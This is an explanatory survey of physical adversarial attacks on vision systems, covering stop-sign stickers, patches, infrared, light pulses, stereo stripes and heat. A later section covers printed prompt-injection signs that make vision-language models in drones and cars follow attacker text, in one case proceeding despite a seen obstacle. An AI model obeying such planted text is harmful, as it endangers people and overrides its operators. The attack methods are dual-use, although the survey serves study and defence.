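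Distance acts much like blur. A sign that is 100 pixels wide in the image at one distance is 50 pixels wide at twice that distance, so each pixel averages the area that four pixels covered before. Viewing the sign from the side squeezes the pattern in only one direction, which misaligns it in a different way.

Printers also introduce errors, because they cannot print every colour a screen can show and do not reproduce the rest exactly. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* repeated Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with 113 printouts and found that colour errors and other printing defects were the main obstacle to the attacks. The attacks that overcame these defects worked poorly on the original image files, because the researchers had fitted the perturbations to photographs of the printouts.

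### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with these losses by including them in the calculation. They looked for a pattern that fools the model on average over many simulated views, and named the method expectation over transformation. Eykholt and colleagues used the same idea for their 2017 stop sign, but restricted the pattern to part of the object and added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot make. With both additions, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

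E[ J(t(x + M·δ), y*) ] + λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ)

- x is a picture of the unaltered object, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants.
- M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying δ by it removes the perturbation from every place where the attacker cannot print or stick anything, such as the background behind a sign.
- t is one simulated view, which might turn the object by 10 degrees, shrink it, darken it and add camera noise. The attacker decides how widely the views may vary and draws them at random.
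- J is the loss for the label y*, and E stands for the average over the random views.
- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and λ sets how heavily size counts. A small λ allows a more conspicuous pattern, which usually survives more views.
- NPS is the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had introduced for their printed eyeglass frames. It rises as the pattern's colours move away from those the printer can make.

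Expectation over transformation differs from an ordinary digital attack because it averages the loss over different views of the sign. For example, an attacker might compare two candidate patterns across five views. The first pattern has a loss of 0.1 in one view, where the wrong label scores 0.90, but a loss of 5 in the other four, where it scores below 0.01. The second has a loss of 0.5 in every view, which gives a score of about 0.61. An attack computed only for the one favourable view would pick the first pattern. Expectation over transformation picks the second, because its average loss is 0.5, compared with 4.02 for the first.

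The simplest way to score printability is to penalise each colour in the pattern by its distance from the nearest colour the printer can make. If the attacker wants pure green, with red, green and blue values of 0, 255 and 0, and the closest the printer comes is 40, 200 and 60, the penalty is about 91. Athalye and colleagues didn't use a list of printable colours because their 3D printer's colours differed from one print to the next. Instead, they treated colour error as one more thing that varies at random between views.

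It is impossible to average over every possible view, so the computer samples a small batch of views at each step, calculates the gradient for each and averages the results. The gradient must be able to pass back through the simulated view to the pattern. This is easy for a solid object in a fixed pose, because each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's painted surface, plus a constant.

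Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation generally had to be larger when the views varied more, and the method doesn't guarantee success for views outside the chosen range. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) avoided part of the printing problem by using ordinary stickers and computing only their position and angle. Poor colour reproduction affects a sticker's position much less than it affects a finely computed pattern. They tested this mainly on face recognition and then extended it to road signs.

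### The turtle, the stop sign and the toaster

Athalye and colleagues first tested expectation over transformation in simulation. They perturbed 1,000 flat images and tested each in 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the intended label in 96.4% of views. For 200 simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour, with the randomly chosen target labels "rifle" and "espresso". The researchers walked around each object and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in only 2. The figures for the baseball were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier had recognised the unaltered prints every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for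 the turtle.

The turtle showed that a change of viewpoint does not always correct a model's error. It is weaker evidence about traffic, because the photographs were stills of two small objects, the attack was white-box, and the simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth. When a car approaches a sign from 200 feet to 20, the sign's apparent size grows tenfold.

Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs for their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), because signs stand outdoors and a moving car's view of them constantly changes. They suspected that simulation alone would miss some physical effects, so they averaged the loss over both real photographs of signs and simulated changes. They attacked two sign classifiers of their own. The first, for American signs, was 91% accurate, and the second, trained mostly on German signs, was 95.7% accurate.

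The indoor tests used still photographs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. An attack succeeded from a position if the classifier gave the target label for the altered sign and the right label for the unaltered one. The classifier labeled a full poster of a subtly altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, and did the same for a real stop sign with black and white stickers. Stickers that spelled LOVE and HATE succeeded from 10 positions. The classifier trained mostly on German signs labeled a stop sign with stickers "Speed Limit 80" from 12.

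For the driving tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and filmed as they drove towards the sign on a straight track, starting about 250 feet away and never exceeding 20 miles an hour. They classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in all of these frames and the stickers in 84.8%. Against the other classifier, stickers succeeded in 87.5%.

These figures are for signs that the researchers cropped by hand, even in the driving videos, so no system had to find the sign in the street. When they cropped the stickered signs less exactly, the rate for the target label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, although both still gave a wrong label at least 90% of the time.

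With the adversarial patch, attackers no longer needed to know what else was in the picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) averaged the loss over many background photographs as well as over positions, sizes and rotations, and put no limit on how the patch could look. Their best-known result is a sticker that makes a classifier label a picture "toaster". A photograph of a banana on a table scored 97% for "banana", but 99% for "toaster" when the sticker was placed beside the banana.

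Brown and colleagues attribute this to how people train classifiers. Each training picture has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the network learns to detect the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than a real object. In the digital tests, which used 400 random photographs for each patch size, it worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. Patches computed on four models also fooled a fifth, though this attack needed a much larger patch than a white-box attack on a single picture would.

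There is much less evidence that the patch works when printed. Brown and colleagues showed it in a photograph and a video but gave no success rate. On a phone app whose model they had no access to, it worked only when it filled a large part of the image, perhaps partly because they had not adjusted its colours for printing. They also expected a patch of this kind to add a false object to a detector's output without removing the real ones, because a detector can report the banana and the toaster separately.

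### Would a passing car be fooled?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these attacks posed little danger to cars. They computed ordinary digital attacks on the YOLO detector, one of which changed pixel values by up to 51 levels out of 255. They then printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At a metre and a half, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

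The attack had lost its effect by a metre and a half. But at that distance the detector also missed most of the ordinary signs, so this is a poor test of how many more an attack can make it miss. Perturbations computed on a sign classifier had a coarser pattern, however, and one kind did more damage at the greater distance. Lu and colleagues inferred that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and weakens at shorter or longer ones.

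Lu and colleagues also attached large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. The one clear exception was a sign that it called a sports ball in two frames and identified correctly in all the others. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over the frames would get the sign right, and that adversarial examples might prove to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". However, none of their attacks had allowed for changes of view, which expectation over transformation was designed to do.

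RP2 worked against a classifier at every distance tested, but its success did not carry over to two standard object detectors. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues, reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN found the altered stop signs in the RP2 photographs and videos about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because the researchers thought the result too obvious to need statistics. They gave several reasons why fooling a classifier had not been enough to fool a detector.

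Cropping matters most. A sign cut out of the picture and resized to 32 by 32 pixels fills the crop whether the car is near or far, so the classifier doesn't have to handle most of the change in size. RP2's own figures fit this objection. With the sign viewed straight on, the stickers gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.64 from 5 feet and 0.68 from 40 feet.

A detector also draws its boxes inexactly. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is the area it shares with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together. A common standard accepts anything above 0.5. For a square sign, a box of the right size scores exactly 0.5 if it is too far left by a third of the sign's width. An adversarial pattern therefore has to work when it is well off-centre in the box or the box is too large or too small.

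The detector has two further advantages over the RP2 classifiers. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers received, so an attacker probably has to change more of them. In earlier tests, Lu and colleagues had found that YOLO detected fewer signs when they cropped away the street, which suggests that it also uses the background as evidence.

Lu and colleagues said that nobody had shown a detector could be fooled, but they left the possibility open by including "currently" in the paper's title.

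### Signs that detectors missed

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry fooled a detector themselves. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of them to compute a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across all the views. Small changes fooled the detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked across many views had to be far more visible.

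The researchers made three such signs, all of which reliably fooled the detector when digitally pasted into video. They then printed the signs, stuck them onto a real stop sign and filmed them from a passing car. Two of the three fooled the detector only occasionally. The third had a much more extreme pattern and was more effective, but the researchers conceded that it was hard to distinguish from the tree behind it, which may have helped.

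Eykholt's group replied the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which describes a printed stop sign and a set of stickers that YOLO missed or mislabelled. The short announcement did not include the method. According to *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), its only evidence was a video made indoors at short range.

Chen and colleagues carried out a fuller test on Faster R-CNN. This detector finds a sign if it labels even one region correctly, so they minimised the average loss over all the regions it proposed and over simulated views. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. In still photographs taken from 15 indoor positions, a sign designed to be detected as a person succeeded in 13. Fainter versions of the attack did badly, and the one aimed at "person" succeeded in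 only 2.

The researchers took the stronger signs to a car park, put each beside a real stop sign and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles an hour from about 200 feet away. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame. Of the 405 frames showing the "person" sign, it reported a person in 190, a stop sign in 1 and nothing in 214. It never reported a stop sign for the other two designs, which appeared in 445 and 367 frames, and it reported nothing in 361 of the 367.

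This is the strongest driving result among the early sign attacks, because the detector had to find the signs without help and the real sign was in the same video. But the real sign was manufactured, while the altered one was printed on paper, which is less reflective. Lu and colleagues had found in July 2017 that YOLO had to be closer to detect even an unaltered printed sign than a real one. The printing, rather than the pattern, may therefore explain some of the frames in which the detector missed the altered sign. An unaltered printed sign beside the altered one would have shown whether it did.

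The attack also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the indoor photographs. Six of the seven detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign with no target label. The "person" sign worked better against some detectors, but three still detected a stop sign in at least 13 photographs.

Eykholt and colleagues published their full results on detectors in July 2018. Their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the simulated views. They also replaced the penalty on size with one on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty favours smooth areas of colour over fine speckle, and they found that the smoother patterns worked from further away. They computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and tested whether they transferred to Faster R-CNN.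 The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

| Attack and place | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Each video began 30 feet from the sign and lasted several seconds. The researchers left open whether the attack would work on a moving vehicle. The transfer figures also rest on a lenient standard for success. The version of Faster R-CNN they used reports only detections with a score of at least 0.8 by default, so an attack that lowered a sign's score from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as hiding it. Chen and colleagues had counted every detection above 0.3.

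Outdoors, YOLO still detected the poster sign in 59 of 215 frames. Eykholt and colleagues argue that a real system would base its decision on the majority of frames, so the attack would succeed. But a car that keeps a detected sign in memory would need far fewer correct frames. The stickers also failed very often near the end of each approach, because part of the pattern had left the camera's view.

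The same study also tested an appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there. Stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO report stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video, with the camera within 10 feet. The researchers called this work preliminary and had spent much less time on it.

The model did not control the car in any of these driving tests, even when Lu and colleagues ran the detector live. In RP2 and ShapeShifter, a person drove and the researchers analysed the film afterwards. The speeds were also low. At 45 miles an hour, a car would cover the 200 feet of the ShapeShifter approach in about three seconds, and the camera would capture fewer frames with more motion blur. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested RP2 and its successors on cars sold to the public.

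Gilmer and colleagues question whether attackers would bother computing stickers. It takes less skill to cover a stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. A self-driving car must cope with all of this anyway. The argument is persuasive for hiding attacks on a single sign, where computed stickers offer the attacker little extra except that other drivers still see the sign and nobody comes to repair it. It is less persuasive for appearing attacks, because no equally simple trick makes a car detect a sign that people do not see.

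### A board that hides a person

Stop signs all look alike, but people differ in clothing, build and posture, so an attacker cannot know in advance exactly what a pattern worn or held by a person will sit on. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a printed board about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body to avoid detection by YOLO v2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the pattern onto every person it found, with random changes in size, angle and brightness, and adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's scores. They also penalised unprintable colours and rough texture.

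They compared patterns designed to lower the probability that the box contains any object, the probability of the label "person", or the product of the two. They tested the patterns by pasting them digitally, as before, into a separate set of photographs.

| Pattern pasted onto each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 77.6% |
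| Lowers the product | 39.3% |
| Lowers the "any object" probability | 26.5% |

The noise control matters because any board covers part of the body, and a board printed with noise hid 13% of people from the detector. The top row is 100% because the test counted only people the detector had found in the original photographs. The pattern that targeted the "person" label did little better than noise. Such patterns tended to make the detector report some other object, and one of the patterns that lowered the product came to resemble a teddy bear, which is also how the detector labeled it.

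Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding the printed board. They reported that it worked quite well when held in the right place, but did not count how often it worked. The pattern transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. The 26.5% figure is a digital, white-box result, so it doesn't measure the chance that a person holding a printed board would get past a security camera. Later researchers also applied printed patches to military targets.

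### Image generators and the edges of signs

Recent work on signs has focused on making the patterns less conspicuous and more effective across different models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, from November 2025, describes an appearing attack called DiffSign. Earlier attacks of this kind adjusted individual pixels and produced noisy patterns that tended to fit one model too closely. DiffSign uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture step by step from a written description. At each step, the attack steers the picture towards one that a detector will classify as a particular sign, and away from features that people would recognise as that sign. The result can resemble a logo or a piece of street art.

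NDD, the earlier attack whose output many people had taken for a real stop sign, used text descriptions alone and could not concentrate the effect on the object instead of the surrounding scene. DiffSign isolates the object while generating the picture. In physical tests with different distances, angles, lighting and types of sign, it succeeded 83.3% of the time on average, about 3.6 times as often as NDD and 4.9 times as often as a pixel-based attack.

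A generator's output is limited by its training data. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time for stop signs but 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which were rare in that data. The researchers therefore added ways to guide the generator's style with a reference picture or a more specific description. DiffSign also needed fewer rounds of expectation over transformation than pixel-based attacks, probably because generated pictures already consist of large, smooth shapes, which stay visible from farther away than speckle.

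On a platform for testing whole driving systems, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the attacks it was compared with never did. This test went further than the 2017 and 2018 studies, which examined only the model's output. The DiffSign researchers also tried the attack on cars from two manufacturers.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, aimed mainly to hide the pattern from people. Most sign attacks cover the number or arrow in the middle, where drivers look. Ji and colleagues confined the perturbation to the sign's outer edge and trained a network to produce patterns that match the sign in colour and texture. They tested four classifiers on images of real signs, then printed some of the altered signs and viewed them from different distances and angles.

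The highest success rate was 90%, which is not an average. The models were also classifiers, so Lu and colleagues' objection to RP2 applies here too, perhaps more strongly. A detector's box is least exact at the sign's edge, where the pattern lies, so a slightly misplaced box could cut off part of the pattern. At a distance, the edge is also only a few pixels wide. These patches have not been tested on a detector from a moving car, so they are better evidence of how little of a sign an attacker needs to change than of what a car would do.

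## Experiments with light, depth patterns and written text

Attackers can also mislead a vision system with light, plain stripes, heat or written words, without printing a computed pattern. These attacks exploit different stages of the system, in which the lens focuses light, the sensor converts it into numbers, software processes the numbers into a picture, and the trained model interprets the picture.

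An altered scene, such as a stop sign with stickers, is an adversarial example in the strict sense when the camera records it accurately but the trained model misreads it. An attack that makes the picture wrong before it reaches the model is sensor deception, and it could lead even a perfect model to the wrong answer.

### Projected images, shadows and infrared

A projector can cast a computed pattern onto a sign and remove it without a trace. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) note that projectors offer the full range of colours and nearly pixel-by-pixel precision, but people can easily see the light. Researchers have also tried projected images on commercial driver-assistance systems.

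Projectors can only add light, so they work best in the dark. If street lamps light a sign at 20 lux, a projector that adds 500 lux to part of the sign makes that part 26 times as bright. In sunlight of 50,000 lux, the same projector makes it only 1% brighter.

A shadow attack blocks part of the light instead. The attacker can choose the shadow's shape and position but can only darken the sign, which allows far fewer patterns than a projector does. A shadow would not look suspicious to passers-by, but one cast by the sun moves during the day and disappears when clouds arrive. Both projections and shadows are adversarial examples, because the camera records the scene accurately and the model makes the error.

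Infrared attacks also exploit the sensor. Camera chips respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and ordinary cameras usually have a filter to block it. According to Zimmer and colleagues, many car cameras lack this filter because it costs money and makes the camera see less well at night. The attack in *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) reflects an infrared laser off traffic signs. Zimmer and colleagues say that earlier infrared attacks could make a model misread a sign but could not reliably control which wrong label it gave, because a laser spot can take so few forms.

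Zimmer and colleagues projected a pattern of small squares with an infrared lamp. They computed the pattern from a classifier's output scores, without access to its weights, and used expectation over transformation to allow for changes in light and position. The attack could make the classifier return a label of their choice. In physical tests, which included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, it succeeded 100% of the time under the best conditions. The pattern is an adversarial example because the researchers fitted it to a model's errors. It reaches the model only if the camera has no infrared filter.

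### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single exposure often cannot capture both a dark road and bright headlights, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. This technique is called temporal high dynamic range, or HDR. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones in dark areas.

Merging exposures assumes that the light stays the same. If a patch of road gives a reading of 5 in a one-millisecond exposure, it should give 50 in a ten-millisecond exposure, since both imply a brightness of 5 per millisecond. If a flash adds 150 to the long exposure alone, that exposure implies 20 per millisecond, and the merged picture may be wrong in ways that depend on the camera's software.

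Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, caused this mismatch on purpose with a pulsing lamp. They didn't need access to the camera or exact synchronisation with it. To separate the effect of timing from that of a bright lamp, they compared the attack with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies. They tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under the attack than under each comparison light.

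| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The other three cameras had no such frames, and two mostly produced brighter pictures under the attack than under steady light. The Wyze, a home security camera, gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Its picture was darker under the pulses than with no lamp, whereas steady light and random flashes both made it much brighter. It also switched on its night lighting in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty comparison trials.

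The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, yet more than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness in both comparisons, so strong flashes evidently disturb parts of a camera's processing other than merging. The Module 3's 8.0% is too close to the HQ Camera's 6.3% to show much about the effect of merging exposures.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera. Without the attack, openpilot's screen showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the attack it showed neither. In 23% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. But a pedestrian became brighter and stood out more. The researchers did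 not measure whether openpilot still detected these objects or would have steered or braked incorrectly.

The attack was weak in daylight. In simulation, it changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8% even at the shortest daytime distances, and at night its effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would have very little time to work.

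This is sensor deception through image processing, because the damage occurs before any trained model receives the picture. The researchers tried a remedy at the same stage, discarding an exposure that does not fit the others. In simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. The researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, but an attacker might disturb more than one. The unoptimised software took 109 milliseconds per picture, longer than three frames of ordinary video.

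### Stripes that change an object's distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the small difference between their pictures. Software takes a point in the left picture, finds the same point in the right picture and measures how far it has shifted. This shift, called the disparity, is large for near objects and small for distant ones:

Z = f · B / d

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and d the disparity in pixels. If f is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, a car seven metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

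The software finds the matching point by comparing small areas of the two pictures. Each candidate disparity gets a matching cost C, which is low when the areas look alike, and the software picks the disparity with the lowest cost. A repeating pattern produces several low costs. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

where x is a point in the left picture, s is the width of one repeat and n is any whole number. Suppose the car carries vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Disparities of 8, 12 and 16 pixels then fit about equally well, but they correspond to distances of 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres. Any small difference between the pictures can tip the choice towards the wrong one.

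In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) traced the weakness to stereo cameras' calibration and the way they sample a scene into pixels. They used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The formula helps explain why the shift away from the camera can be larger. In the example above, a 4-pixel error can add 3.5 metres but subtract only 1.75.

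According to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving software framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

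Making an obstacle appear closer is easier to exploit than making it appear farther away, because one brief false reading can trigger braking. To make a car hit an obstacle, an attacker would probably have to keep the distance wrong for much of the approach, and the half-second result is no evidence that this is possible.

The attack worked on two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The existing defences the researchers tried were ineffective. Their own defence uses similarity scores to detect and suppress suspicious depth estimates. The university reports that the researchers tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle.

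*DepthVanish* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Simply repeating a pattern inside a patch did not fool the model, which still estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Repetition makes the match ambiguous, but the patch's edges and surroundings may have provided enough unique detail to settle it. The University of Florida says that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place, so the two studies may differ mainly in their patterns, placement and models.

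Stripes that fool a conventional matching algorithm deceive the depth-sensing system at the processing stage, but they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense because the algorithm has no training. The same stripes are adversarial examples when they fool a trained depth model, even though nobody computed them to fool that model. A fence with the same kind of pattern can also cause errors without an attacker.

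Two other attacks on depth estimation use sensor deception at the camera lens. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how two light sources create glare and lens flare in a stereo camera. The matching software can pair one source's glare in the left picture with the other's in the right, and calculate a distance to an obstacle that does not exist. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes an attack on cars that estimate distance from a single camera. The attacker needs access to the outside of the car to fix an extra lens in front of the camera, which distorts the picture the model uses to estimate distance.

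### Heat

Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit, which makes them useful at night and in fog. Their software has to fit a wide range of temperatures into 256 levels of brightness. The simplest method makes the coldest point black and the hottest white, and scales everything else proportionally between them.

A single very hot object can therefore hide a person. Suppose a road is at 15 degrees, a pedestrian's surface is at 33 and the hottest thing in view is at 40. The pedestrian is then about 184 levels brighter than the road. If an object at 200 degrees enters the picture, the difference shrinks to about 25 levels and the pedestrian nearly disappears into the background.

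Vehicle cameras use more elaborate methods to preserve contrast, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, found that a common one behaves like the simple method when a scene contains many temperatures. They drove at 40 km/h towards a person standing beside a heat lamp, using three cameras and three object detectors. With one camera, all three detectors missed the person in every image. With another, two detectors missed the person in every image and the third in 93% of images. With the third camera, which used a different processing method, the detectors missed the person in 43% to 78% of images.

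The attack depends on the scene and the camera's settings. For a test with a person crossing at night, the researchers set one camera to behave as it would in a scene with widely varying temperatures. They found that 19 to 32% of images in a standard thermal driving dataset met the condition for this behaviour, depending on the setting. The 100% miss rate therefore shows how badly detection can fail once the flaw is active, but an attacker could not count on that in every street.

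*The Heat is On* also describes two ways to create false obstacles, one of which uses the camera's own recalibration. Thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes to remove errors that build up in the sensor. If a hot shape is in view then, the software treats some of its heat as sensor error and keeps subtracting it after the shape has gone. A human-shaped heat source therefore leaves a human-shaped mark in the image, which can last for minutes. In road tests at 40 km/h, detectors reported a person in at least 91.8% of images from the most affected camera and at least 55.1% from the least affected. The source first had to be within about three metres of the camera, for instance while the car waited in traffic.

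The second kind of false obstacle is a reflection inside the lens. The researchers tested it in motion only at 2.5 km/h, because their heat source had to be within one or two metres. Success ranged from 24% to 76%, depending on the detector.

All three are sensor deception, two through image processing and one through the lens. A detector that reports a person in these pictures is responding to a human shape that is really there in the image. By contrast, an attacker who wears hot and cold patches or carries a board of light bulbs changes the heat pattern of the scene itself. The camera records that pattern accurately, so these are adversarial examples. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, reports that cheap boards of bulbs reduced a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video.

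### Words that a model believes or obeys

Models trained on both images and language can be misled by words written in a picture, a weakness that an ordinary sign classifier does not have. CLIP, which many such systems use to process images, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. Photographs that contain a written word often have captions with the same word. As a result, writing "knife" on a mug can move the picture's list towards the list for the caption "knife".

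*Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, uses the term "typographic attack" for misleading a vision model with written words. It cites a benchmark named SCAM, in which such words reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. These attacks are adversarial examples in the strict sense because the camera records the word correctly but the model gives the wrong answer about the object.

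Larger vision-language models can also follow written instructions. Such a model converts the operator's request and the camera picture into the same kind of number lists, which a language model processes together to produce an answer. Nothing in this process reliably separates the operator's words from words on a poster. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that a model may treat any text it reads as a command, regardless of who wrote it.

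In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested written signs on three systems that use these models. One chose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, one chose a car's next action, and one helped a drone find a particular vehicle. The researchers could query the models and knew the operator's standing instructions, but had no access to the weights. They used software to search for effective wording and colours, then tested the signs on new images. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

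| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a vehicle | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

Without a sign, InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's answer a third of the time in the driving test, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer errors than InternVL2.5 without a sign and far more with one. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs were more effective on GPT-4o because it reads better. In a separate flight simulation, a drone always chose the safe roof until the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the other roof, which had debris on it. The drone then chose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

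The researchers also tested printed signs with a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other robot and 93% with one at the side. The figures for InternVL2.5 were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one case, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and warned of a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign said to.

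In that case the model interpreted the picture correctly but made the wrong decision. Researchers call this prompt injection, which means inserting unauthorised instructions into a model's input. It fits the wider definition of an adversarial example, but it does not depend on a small or hidden perturbation, and people can read the same words. The attack works at the model stage by exploiting the model's failure to separate information from instructions.

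Both models in *CHAI* are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. Ling and colleagues tested printed instructions on ten models, without needing to know what the user had asked. The attacks succeeded between 70 and 98% of the time in simulation, and more than 80% of the time with a camera on a real ground vehicle, despite changes in distance, lighting and motion blur. They note that these models are still too slow for safety-critical control in cars, where they mostly help to describe or explain a scene. Attackers may also try to slow the models further. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long.

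Telling a model to ignore all written text would block these attacks, but it would also make the model ignore real road signs. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, but drove past a "Road Closed" sign when told to drive forward. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring proof of identity would not work on public streets either, because a car may need to obey a road worker it has never encountered. The 2026 study's system instead compares the words with the rest of the picture. In a simulated drone landing, it rejected a misleading sign on a roof because people were standing there.

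## Tests on cars that are on sale

Carmakers keep the models in their sign readers secret, so researchers who test a car on sale usually see only what the dashboard displays and how the car moves. They can't see the model's scores behind a wrong answer, and often can't tell why an attack failed. But a real car has parts that laboratory detectors lack, including the maker's camera and the software that decides when to accept a detected sign.

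### Early tests on one or two cars

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (March 2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. The researchers had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed images to its neural networks and read the outputs, which an ordinary attacker could not do.

The researchers started with the windscreen wipers, which the car switches on when a network classifies a camera image as showing rain. Altering an image in a way people could not see raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82. To get a similar effect through the camera, the researchers put a television in front of the car and searched for a pattern to display, using the car's rain score as a guide. Fine speckle did little, perhaps because the camera could not resolve it, but a coarser texture started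 the wipers.

They next tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice even the smallest set that worked. The researchers concluded that the car recognised lanes well, and guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. They then wondered whether a network that recognises such poor lines would also mistake other marks for lines, and found that it did. While the car was steering itself, a few small stickers on the road at a junction led it into the oncoming lane.

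Tesla said in a statement, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, that drivers can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to do so. This is a reasonable answer for a car with an attentive driver, but not for a driverless car.

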